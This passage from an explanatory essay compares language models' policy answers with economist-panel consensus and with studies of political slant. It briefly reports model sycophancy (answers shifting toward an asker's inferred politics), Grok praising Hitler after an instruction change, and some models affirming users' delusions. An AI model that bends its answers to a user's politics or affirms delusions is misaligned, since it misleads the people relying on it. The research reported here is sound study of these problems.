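# Whether language models' policy recommendations follow expert consensus or a political slant

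## What a policy recommendation contains and how experts are surveyed

Language models are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People ask them what governments should do about rents, tariffs, taxes, crime and immigration, and an answer to such a question is a policy recommendation. Researchers compare these answers with expert consensus, the position that most surveyed specialists in a field hold, and check them for political slant, a systematic tilt toward the positions of one political side. Answers can match expert consensus and still look slanted if the experts are closer to one party than the public is, and they can also depart from the consensus without favouring any side. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to be careful about what a recommendation contains and what surveys of experts have measured.

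### Facts and values in the minimum wage

Suppose a government considers raising the minimum wage by 10 per cent. An adviser who recommends for or against the rise relies on a forecast of how many workers will get more pay and how many will lose a job or fail to find one. The adviser also relies on a value judgement about how much a raise for one worker counts against a lost job for another, which better data cannot settle, though they can correct the forecast.

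Two advisers can therefore accept the same forecast and disagree about the policy. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) asked American labour economists for their best estimates, and the median respondent expected a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage to lower teenage employment by 1 per cent. Among 1,000 teenagers who all earn the minimum, 10 would then lose their jobs and 990 would earn 10 per cent more, assuming their hours don't change. The group's total earnings would rise by 8.9 per cent. An adviser who judges the policy by total earnings will back the rise, while one who puts the worst-off first, and counts the ten as the worst-off, will oppose it. Further study of teenage employment would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how to weigh the gains against the losses.

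Economists argue about both a policy's effects and how to value them. In 2013, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of leading academic economists about raising it to $9. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a modest increase to eliminate some low-skilled jobs, but thought low-skilled workers could still expect to earn more overall. Robert Hall of Stanford objected that the gains would go to somewhat more skilled workers at the expense of the least skilled. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote only, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like". A social welfare function is a rule for adding up gains and losses across different people, so Goolsbee was treating the whole question as one of values.

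Two other panelists, Pete Klenow of Stanford and Christopher Udry of Northwestern, instead compared a higher minimum wage with the earned income tax credit, which tops up low earnings through the tax system, and preferred the credit. A recommendation usually involves a comparison with alternatives, which often go unstated. An economist may think a higher minimum wage is better than doing nothing but worse than a tax credit, so whether that economist "supports" it depends on which comparison the questioner had in mind.

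### The Clark Center panel

The panel began in September 2011 as the IGM Economic Experts Panel. The centre now runs three panels, for the United States, Europe and finance, and Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes every member as a senior academic at an elite research university. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) reports that the designers of the US panel gave the top seven departments equal representation. According to *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), the organisers also look for a mix of regions and ages, and for Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The panels therefore measure opinion at the top of the academic profession and leave out nearly all economists in government and business. There is no equivalent panel for, say, criminologists' views on policing.

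Panelists respond to a statement by choosing "strongly agree," "agree," "uncertain," "disagree," "strongly disagree" or "no opinion," or they can leave it unanswered. According to the blog Adam Smith, Esq., writing when the panel launched, "uncertain" means that the panelist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" means that the panelist does not feel qualified to judge. Each panelist who votes also gives a confidence score from 1 to 10.

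The centre then publishes two sets of shares. As the Clark Center's *Methodology* sets out, the plain shares are percentages of the whole panel, including those who did not answer. The weighted shares leave non-answers out and count each vote by its confidence:

weighted share of an answer = (sum of the confidence scores of those who chose it) ÷ (sum of the confidence scores of all who voted)

A vote at confidence 10 thus counts ten times as much as a vote at confidence 1. Weighting can change the results considerably. For example, the Clark Center's poll *Housing in New York* lists every vote on the statement that looser land-use rules would substantially increase private housing investment over ten years. Of 45 panelists, 41 answered and 39 of them agreed or strongly agreed. Darrell Duffie of Stanford was uncertain, though only about whether the effect would be "substantial", and David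 Autor of MIT disagreed at the lowest possible confidence. Those who strongly agreed were also more confident, so their share grows from 31 per cent of the panel to 46 per cent of the weighted vote.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Strongly disagree | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser land-use rules in New York would substantially boost housing investment | 31% | 56% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 9% |
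| Same, weighted by confidence | 46% | 52% | 2% | under 1% | 0% | left out |
| A $9 minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 0% | 34% | 24% | 32% | 0% | 11% |
| Same, weighted by confidence | 0% | 40% | 22% | 38% | 0% | left out |
| A $9 minimum wage, indexed to inflation, would be desirable because its costs are small beside its benefits | 5% | 42% | 32% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
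| Same, weighted by confidence | 10% | 52% | 23% | 10% | 6% | left out |

The same kind of economist split almost evenly on the minimum wage and jobs, with 13 agreeing, 12 disagreeing and 9 uncertain. Some of the disagreement was about the word "noticeably". David Cutler of Harvard expected finding work to become a bit harder but hesitated over the word, and Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought it "a reach". According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, the centre has used only two terms for the size of an effect since September 2022. "Substantial" means the effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" means its direction is clear even if its importance is not.

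Researchers who score language models need one right answer for each statement, and they often use the modal vote, the answer that the most panelists chose. The modal vote is a fair summary of the panel's views on land-use rules, but on the minimum wage and jobs it is "agree" by a margin of one economist. A model that answered "disagree" would be marked wrong even though 12 panelists gave the same answer. Gürdal and Torul (2026) use this method in *Silicon Experts* but warn that matching an answer is not the same as being correct when only a plurality backs it.

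The usual measure of expert disagreement is the standard deviation of the votes, the typical distance between one vote and the average. With the five answers numbered 1 to 5, it is about 0.6 for the land-use statement and 0.9 for the one on jobs. It doesn't show whether most experts favor one side. The statement that the $9 minimum wage would be desirable has nearly the same standard deviation as the one on jobs, yet 18 panelists backed it and only 4 opposed it.

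Those two results also bear on the split between facts and values. Thirteen economists expected noticeable harm to job-seekers but only four rejected the policy, so some of the thirteen must have been uncertain about it or in favour of it.

Most statements in the panel's polls concern a policy's effects, not whether a government should adopt it, but readers tend to infer a recommendation. In the same New York poll, 32 of the 41 who answered disagreed that a four-year freeze on stabilised rents would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, and only 3 agreed. Several of them added that sitting tenants would gain. A voter who cares most about keeping those tenants in their homes could agree with all of this and still want the freeze. Fortune (2025), reporting on Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor on a promise of such a freeze, wrote that economists "universally, hate rent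 control", and cited a 2012 poll in which 2 per cent of top economists agreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing. That poll supports a strong claim about housing supply, but the economists did not vote on whether to protect existing tenants even if supply suffered. The Clark Center's own commentary sometimes treats answers about effects as recommendations too. Its *Cheap Groceries?*, on a 2026 poll about city-owned grocery stores, presents answers about subsidies and administrative costs as the panel's "advice to the Mayor".

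### What divides economists, and what does not

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists' policy disputes usually come from different forecasts rather than different values. Fuchs and colleagues tested this in the summer of 1996 with a questionnaire for labour economists and public economists (specialists in taxes and public spending) at 40 leading American universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists. Respondents rated their support for each policy from 0 to 100, gave numerical estimates of the effects that seemed relevant to it, and answered four questions on values, such as how they would trade efficiency against equality.

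Opinions on policy were widely scattered. Of 13 proposals, only a higher gasoline tax had three quarters of respondents on one side. On raising the minimum wage the average was 53, close to neutral, and the middle half of the answers ran from 37 to 76. To find out why, Fuchs and colleagues combined the four value answers into one left-right score and fitted an equation for each policy:

support for the policy = constant + b₁ × (values score) + b₂ × (estimates of effects) + remainder

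For the minimum wage, estimates of teenage job loss alone accounted for 2.5 per cent of the variation in support. The values score alone accounted for 51 per cent, and adding the job-loss estimates explained essentially nothing more. The pattern was similar for most other policies in labour economics and weaker in public economics. Some policies were exceptions. After allowing for values, economists who blamed more of the pay gap between men and women on discrimination were more inclined to keep affirmative action, and those who expected state funding of schools to raise test scores were more likely to favour that funding.

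This is good evidence against Friedman's view, though probably weaker than the percentages make it look. The values score averages four answers while the job-loss estimate is a single number, so the estimate is noisier, and noise weakens a measured link. Fuchs and colleagues mention a 1996 survey by Robert Whaples in which labour economists who expected larger job losses did support the minimum wage less, although Whaples had not controlled for values. They also consider a deeper objection, that people who believe redistribution does great economic damage may report caring little about equality because of that damage, so their stated values partly reflect a forecast. They do not accept this, partly because answers to the value questions were much more closely correlated with each other than answers on separate policies were, but they concede that they could not devise a test to rule it out.

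In the Clark Center panel's answers to its first 80 statements, Gordon and Dahl found that economists contradicted the consensus in 6 per cent of responses, either by disagreeing where the consensus was to agree or the reverse. On 32 of the statements, none did. Economists agreed most where a large literature already existed. The share of uncertain answers was roughly 25 percentage points lower on those statements than on statements with no literature.

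Gordon and Dahl also tested whether the panelists split into two political camps, a market-oriented one that trusts market outcomes and wants limited government, and an intervention-oriented one that favours government action. For the statements most likely to divide the camps, they marked the answer that a market-oriented economist would give and checked whether some panelists consistently gave it while others consistently did not. The votes looked as they would if every panelist had the same chance of giving each answer. Economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, did not vote alike either.

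Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the questions economists were asked. Fuchs and colleagues asked whether they favoured a policy, while the panel's questions are mostly about what a policy would do. Gordon and Dahl also counted an "uncertain" vote as compatible with consensus. Under a stricter measure that required everyone to give the same answer, with strong and mild agreement pooled, 30 per cent of responses differed from the most common one. Fuchs's separate survey of health economists fits the idea that the type of question matters. On a scale from 0 (all give the same answer) to 1 (they divide evenly), their disagreement averaged 0.52 on what determines health and health spending, and 0.77 on health policy.

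Critics thought claims of consensus were overstated. The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, whose title continues with "Not", compared Gordon and Dahl's result with a survey of economics professors on seventeen proposals for more government action. Only 49.3 per cent of the professors opposed a higher minimum wage, and the Democratic voters among them often gave very different answers from the Republican voters. Gürdal and Torul, reviewing the later research, list ideology, institutional affiliation and overconfidence as the main sources of disagreement among panelists, and cite a 2023 study by Kozlowski and Van Gunten. The role of affiliation fits poorly with Gordon and Dahl's finding that departments made no difference, but the early panel, with 41 members and 80 statements, may have been too small to show the pattern.

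Fuchs and colleagues counted 56 per cent Democrats and 14 per cent Republicans among the labour economists, and 57 and 18 per cent among the public economists. Democrats scored well to the left of Republicans on values, and after accounting for values, party explained little more of their policy views. The American academics who serve as the benchmark therefore lean Democratic. This lean matters most when a question depends on how to weigh gains against losses, and least when a large body of research has settled what a policy does.

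### Economists and the public

Sapienza and Zingales compared the panel's views with the public's. Between December 2011 and December 2012, they put 19 of the panel's statements, in plainer wording, to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. On average, the share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between economists and the public. Zingales was a member of the panel and a director of the initiative that ran it.

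Politics explains little of that gap. The panel gave much more liberal answers than the public to three general questions about government and inequality, and it trusted both government and markets more. But when Sapienza and Zingales compared the economists only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, a group whose political answers resembled the panel's, the gap shrank only to 30 points. The largest gaps also did not put the economists consistently to the left. About 95 per cent of them thought that the North American Free Trade Agreement had made Americans better off on average, against 46 per cent of the public. Only 11 per cent thought that "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment, against 76 per cent of the public. And 93 per cent thought that a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than standards for cars, against 23 per cent of the public. A model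 that repeated the panel's answers to these three questions would sound both pro-trade and pro-tax, and each answer would be one that most of the public did not share.

The public does not seem to disagree with economists mainly because it doesn't know what they think. Telling people that nearly all experts preferred the carbon tax raised support for it from 23 to 26 per cent. Economists took the survey statements literally, while the public was often answering a different question. Among economists, 92 per cent agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 per cent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public gave almost the same answer to both, at 46 and 43 per cent. On the carbon tax, economists could assume that the government would return the revenue. When the researchers told people who preferred standards for cars that the revenue would be returned,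 only 17 per cent changed their minds, and about half of the others did not trust the government to keep the promise. Sapienza and Zingales conclude that the panel's answers are a poor tool for making policy. It seems safer to conclude that the answers are informative about what a policy does under textbook conditions, but that a recommendation also requires a judgement about whether those conditions will hold.

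### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model can then plausibly continue almost any text, including an opinion column from either political side. In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant. People compare answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model toward answers that such raters prefer. Developers also write rules of conduct, such as how to handle contested political questions, and train the model on answers that follow them.

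A slant could enter at any of these points. The text may contain more writing from one side, raters may reward positions they share, and a rule that its writers think is neutral may favour one party's framing. The habit of quoting experts could also enter at any of them. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and newspapers report what economists think, raters may prefer answers that cite an authority, and the rules may call for established findings. Tuning can also change how firmly a model answers without changing which side it takes. Gürdal and Torul compared 15 models with the panel and found that the models almost never chose "strongly agree", which they attribute to tuning.

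A model's policy answers can also be sycophantic or poorly calibrated. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views or identity it attributes to the person asking. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated adviser is 80 per cent sure, the answer is right about 80 per cent of the time. Economists are not especially well calibrated themselves. Fuchs and colleagues asked them to give a range around each estimate that they were 95 per cent sure of, and on most questions a large share of the ranges did not include even the average of their colleagues' estimates.

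## The view that models pass on expert opinion

Several writers think that language models, whatever slant training leaves in them, will affect public debate mainly by spreading what experts believe. The British philosopher Dan Williams made the fullest case in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on his blog, Conspicuous Cognition, on 3 March 2026. Williams calls models a "technocratising" force, meaning that they return influence over public opinion to specialists. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his essay. Later in March, John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tried to measure the effect.

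### Williams's argument

Williams begins with social media. Newspapers and broadcasters once decided which opinions reached a large audience, and they mostly left out ideas that educated elites rejected. Social media let anyone publish. In Williams's account, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised, this helped populists less by spreading fake news than by showing voters how many others shared views the establishment disliked and making it easier to organise around those views.

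He thinks language models have the opposite effect, partly because of what they are trained on. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay with a similar thesis, lists the largest sources of training text for two older models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. They are Google's patent archive, Wikipedia, the document site Scribd, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals. Newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of this text than of the internet. Later training steers models further toward mainstream answers, and many models now also look up sources before they reply. According to Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, an essay on a climate science website, it takes effort to get a model to cast doubt on climate change.

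AI companies also have commercial reasons to want accuracy. They sell competence, whereas a social media platform loses nothing when a false story holds people's attention. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes Williams as saying that the goal of selling "expert-level intelligence" works against partisan or false content, as do the legal and reputational risks. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for a model that misstates case law. Vox also doubts that a company could bias a model to flatter people's politics without making it less accurate at work. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its model, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes.

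This incentive is probably much stronger for facts than for policy. A law firm will notice a court case that a model invented, but no customer loses money because a model gives slightly more weight to sitting tenants than to future ones. The Argument cites a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers had shifted to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. Grok remained usable, so an owner can apparently change a model's answers on economic policy without ruining the product.

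Finally, Williams thinks a model can persuade people better than a bare statement that experts agree, because it can answer each person's particular doubts. Sapienza and Zingales found that such statements did little to change opinions on the carbon tax. With a model, someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism can ask about one piece of evidence after another, and the model will not get tired or talk down to them. According to Vox, users also lose little by conceding a point, because the conversation is usually private and they aren't competing with the model for status. The columnist Richard Hanania (2026), who also welcomes the change, observes that conspiracy theorists often know more about their subject than the people who argue with them, and that few humans will spend the hours needed to reply. He cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with a model weakened people's belief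 in conspiracy theories for months.

According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says he believes it mainly because of his own extensive use of models. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science paper, is more sceptical and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that lasting changes in opinion at scale will remain difficult.

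### A shared picture of reality

Williams builds on *Pro-social media*, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews argues that language models bring people's pictures of reality closer together. Matthews distinguishes "diverging" media, such as the printing press and social media, which expose a population to a wider range of accounts of the world, from "converging" media, such as American network television, which give most people roughly the same account. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. He classes models as converging because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies instructions or context.

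Matthews's main example comes from X, Musk's social network, where users can ask Grok to check a post. In January 2026, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Grok's answers to users contradicted this, and Matthews reports that rival models gave similar answers. He is less sure about long conversations, in which some models have ended up supporting a user's delusions. He suspects this happens to a minority of users but says he doesn't know.

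One case about the contents of a video is weak evidence of how often models converge, and a larger study found much less convergence than Matthews's example suggests. The economist Thomas Renault and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million requests for fact-checks that users of X made to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes their results in an essay that Asia Times republished. When both rated a post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

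The comparison with human fact-checkers gives Williams more support. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports later figures from the same research. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent). But the fact-checkers often disagreed, so many of the claims that people argue about online had no settled expert answer for a model to pass on.

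Smith also expects convergence, but through a different mechanism from the one Williams describes. A Democrat who talks about politics mostly hears from other Democrats, but a model has learned from text by both parties. Talking to it is more like hearing from the average of the country, so if it persuades people at all, it pulls them to the middle. A model that averages what everyone has written will give answers near the middle of public opinion, while one that gives extra weight to journals and newspapers will give answers nearer to expert opinion, which may differ. Smith concedes in a footnote that a belief everyone shares can still be false.

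### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch's article of 28 March 2026 was headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American voters, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no political background, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched the simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

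Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, which moved most users to the right but moved conservative hardliners back toward the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all guided conversations toward the centre-left, by similar amounts. Most of their users moved slightly left, while those on the far left moved back toward the centre. On average, hardliners on both sides moved toward the centre even when the chatbot knew their politics. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

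The simulated users did not actually change their minds, however. James Rosen-Birch, a technologist writing in UnHerd (2026), pointed out that Burn-Murdoch had calculated their final views with a fixed rule:

final view = 0.8 × user's starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

The rule makes convergence almost inevitable. Suppose positions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and users at −8 and +8 both hear an answer at −2. Each moves a fifth of the way toward it, to −6.8 and +6, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8. Any answer given to both users would shrink the gap by a fifth, however biased or wrong it was. If the chatbot flatters its users and answers them differently, the gap still shrinks as long as the two answers are closer together than the users were. The simulation can therefore show that chatbots' answers vary less than Americans' opinions do,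 and where on the scale those answers lie, but the size of their effect on users is an assumption.

Burn-Murdoch supported the 20 per cent weight with a persuasion experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Rosen-Birch objects that the models in the experiment, unlike ordinary chatbots, had instructions to persuade people, and that its results do not support a uniform shift of 20 per cent. Experiments with ordinary conversations have had mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice drew people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, while *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no narrowing of the gap between the parties' supporters.

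Grok's different direction also matters more than the headline suggests. Under Burn-Murdoch's rule, a person who keeps talking to one chatbot ends up near its position. Grok's fact-checking requests come disproportionately from Republicans, and Perplexity's from Democrats. If each side settles on its own model, both could become more moderate and still hold different positions.

### A moderate answer and an expert answer

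Burn-Murdoch wrote that chatbots nudge people toward "more moderate and expert-aligned stances", as if the two went together. They can differ, because a moderate answer is close to the middle of public opinion, while an expert answer is the one most surveyed specialists give.

On climate change, an answer halfway between the scientists and the sceptics would be moderate but wrong. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post critical of Burn-Murdoch, recalls that news media undermined the scientific consensus by airing lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of "balance". If Skeptical Science is right about how reluctant models are to cast doubt on climate change, their answers agree with the scientists, which fits Williams's explanation better than Smith's.

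Economists and the public differ just as much on how to cut emissions. Nearly all the economists in Sapienza and Zingales's survey thought a carbon tax would do so more cheaply than car standards, but most of the public did not. A model that moved people toward the economists' view would therefore move most of them away from the middle of public opinion, which favours the standards. A left-right scale might not show this difference, since both policies are government action on climate and could receive the same score.

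Most of the survey's topics cannot be checked this way. In the Cooperative Election Study, voters answer questions about issues such as abortion and gun control. Specialists can estimate some of the effects of a law on these issues, but they cannot supply a right answer about whether to pass it. The conspiracy theories are an exception, because evidence settles questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, and on those the chatbots followed the experts. For economic policy, a direct comparison with economists is better evidence than a drift to the centre, and Gürdal and Torul found that models usually agree with the direction of the economists' consensus.

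Even "moderate" depends on how the researcher draws the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky, From Arse to Elbow concluded that the survey data accentuated differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the users whom the chatbots moved away from the extreme held ordinary Democratic views. An average over many topics can also mislead. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of American voters, and found that the models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics offset one another. A chatbot that is centre-left on average over 61 topics may therefore give moderate answers on only a few of them.

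### The charge of defending the establishment

From Arse to Elbow's larger complaint is that centrists welcome chatbots because chatbots push other opinions to the margins, and that calling the result "objective reality" hides an ideology. Some fringe opinions turn out to be right, and a model that repeats conventional wisdom will be wrong wherever the experts are. In an example from Matthews's own history of television, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later he could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country and its news organisations had changed.

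Banjo (2026), in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, similarly fears that models will lead people back to the conventional wisdom of the recent past. When a friend asked Claude for the best business books, the list began with Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, a celebration of globalisation from 2005. Roper worries instead that a few technology companies would replace the old media owners and be less interested than a news organisation in challenging the powerful.

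Williams accepts part of this. He compares models to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, where specialists would gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials. According to Hvylya, Williams grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", that models may reduce the diversity of views, and that Lippmann trusted experts too much. But he argues that models are still more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. Smith answers the charge of elitism more directly. He argues that social media gave power to a small number of aggressive posters at the expense of a quiet majority, so a pull to the middle may be the more democratic outcome. He admits that people in the 1950s found conformity stifling, but thinks the United States has since gone too far the other way.

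The comparison with social media is a reasonable reply about accuracy, at least for someone who would otherwise read a feed full of conspiracy theories. It is a weaker reply about how experts' mistakes get corrected. Vox points out that chatbots already take revenue from news organisations, which will then publish less of the reporting that models learn from. The comparison also doesn't help with questions of value. If a model recommends a middle course on rent control and presents it as what experts think, it attributes to economists a value judgement that they did not make.

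Another worry is that the consensus won't last. Skeptical Science says models could fragment, with people seeking out the ones that reinforce what they already believe. Hanania expects little demand for such models, since people who want to believe a partisan source also want to think it is telling the truth, and most buyers choose the more useful product. His example is the "Freedom Phone", which conservative influencers promoted for $500 in 2021 as an escape from censorship by technology companies. It turned out to be a rebranded Chinese handset that normally sold for $119. Republicans also ask for fact-checks on X more often than Democrats do, even though Grok and Perplexity rate Republican posts as false more often.

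## The view that models lean to the left

In the Financial Times simulation, three of the four chatbots moved most of their users toward the centre-left. Many researchers, and many American conservatives, think this lean matters more than what models have learned from experts. They argue that when people ask what a government should do, models tend to recommend what left-of-centre parties recommend, even on questions that no expert could settle. They add that people may take the answer for neutral advice. The Trump administration has made a similar complaint about "woke AI".

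### Questionnaires and readers

The earliest studies gave models questionnaires written for people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to nine models. The models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than untuned models did. Other researchers used statements from voting-advice websites, which match voters to parties. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises their result as a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian leaning". Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, asked ChatGPT each question 100 times to average out variation in its answers, and found that it leaned toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. Rozado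 (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and all but one of the tests placed most of the models left of centre.

Newer models give similar results. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three questionnaires. However, their answers shifted substantially to the right when the person asking seemed to be conservative.

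People seldom ask a chatbot to take a political quiz. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead studied how ordinary readers judge ordinary answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way each leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 such judgements.

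*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Musk's company xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

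The strongest part of this evidence is that Democrats also saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their distrust of technology companies might explain it. Democrats had no such motive, and one might expect them to find left-leaning answers reasonable.

Two answers about whether the United States should keep the death penalty help to explain what readers noticed. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the penalty because it gives nobody a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder, and readers placed it on the left. One of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and readers found its answer more neutral. Instructing other models to take a neutral stance moved their answers in the same direction. Words such as "balance" and "complex" became more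 common, and readers trusted the answers more.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left. Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five models. All groups, including independents, rated answers without a slant as much higher in quality.

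Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests that seem to show little political bias in their models. Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. In his group's data, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of human readers, so a favourable score from a model is weak evidence that the public would see little slant.

Hall accepts that readers' ratings also have a limit, since readers may see a false answer as neutral or a true one as partisan. He and his colleagues reduced this problem by asking about topics "with no clear right answer", where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. Their results are therefore good evidence of a lean on questions of value, but they don't show whether models misstate what a tariff or a rent freeze would do.

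### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six newer models political questions. The newspaper classified each answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
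| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model in the test, gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which one public insurer covers everyone. Like DeepSeek's model, it also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

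Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still leaned left more often than right. On transgender rights it gave only right-leaning answers, in line with Musk's public statements. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on that topic. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", leaned left far more often than right.

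Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and never presented only the right-leaning side. When the models were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy.

That example shows why the percentages are not error rates. The Post's categories record whether an answer includes both sides, but an answer can include both and weigh them badly, or give only one because there are few good arguments for the other. The Decoder makes a similar point about topics on which right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. This point applies less to top tax rates or single-payer insurance. Those choices depend partly on how much weight to give equality, and a user needs to hear both sets of arguments to decide.

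Gemini had the least slant in both rounds of readers' ratings and in the Post's test. Other companies' rankings were much less stable. DeepSeek went from near neutral in the first round of ratings to second place in the Post's table, and Grok went from the furthest left in 2025 to below Claude. Both the models and the methods changed between tests, so it's hard to tell how much the slant of either company's models really changed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, did find that only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

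### Votes in three parliaments

A lean toward Democrats might be peculiar to American politics, which has only two large parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models with parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, along with each party's votes. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only the proposal. The models then had to answer "for", "against" or, for Spanish motions, "abstain".

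In all three countries the models agreed most often with left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least often with conservative and far-right ones. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish showed the same pattern. Rewording the instruction changed some votes, especially in the smaller models, but not the overall result.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions. They fitted an equation that predicts political scientists' ratings of a party on economics and culture from the party's votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models came out on the centre-left, less far left than the agreement figures suggest. On cultural questions in the Netherlands, they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, than to progressive ones.

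The agreement figures may partly reflect a tendency to answer "for", whatever the motion. Most motions call for government action. A model with this tendency will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, and if those parties are on the left, the model will look left-wing regardless of how it assesses the policies.

A further experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers gave the models the same motions again, each time naming a party as the proposer, and measured

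shift for a party = (% of motions supported with the party named) − (% supported with no party named)

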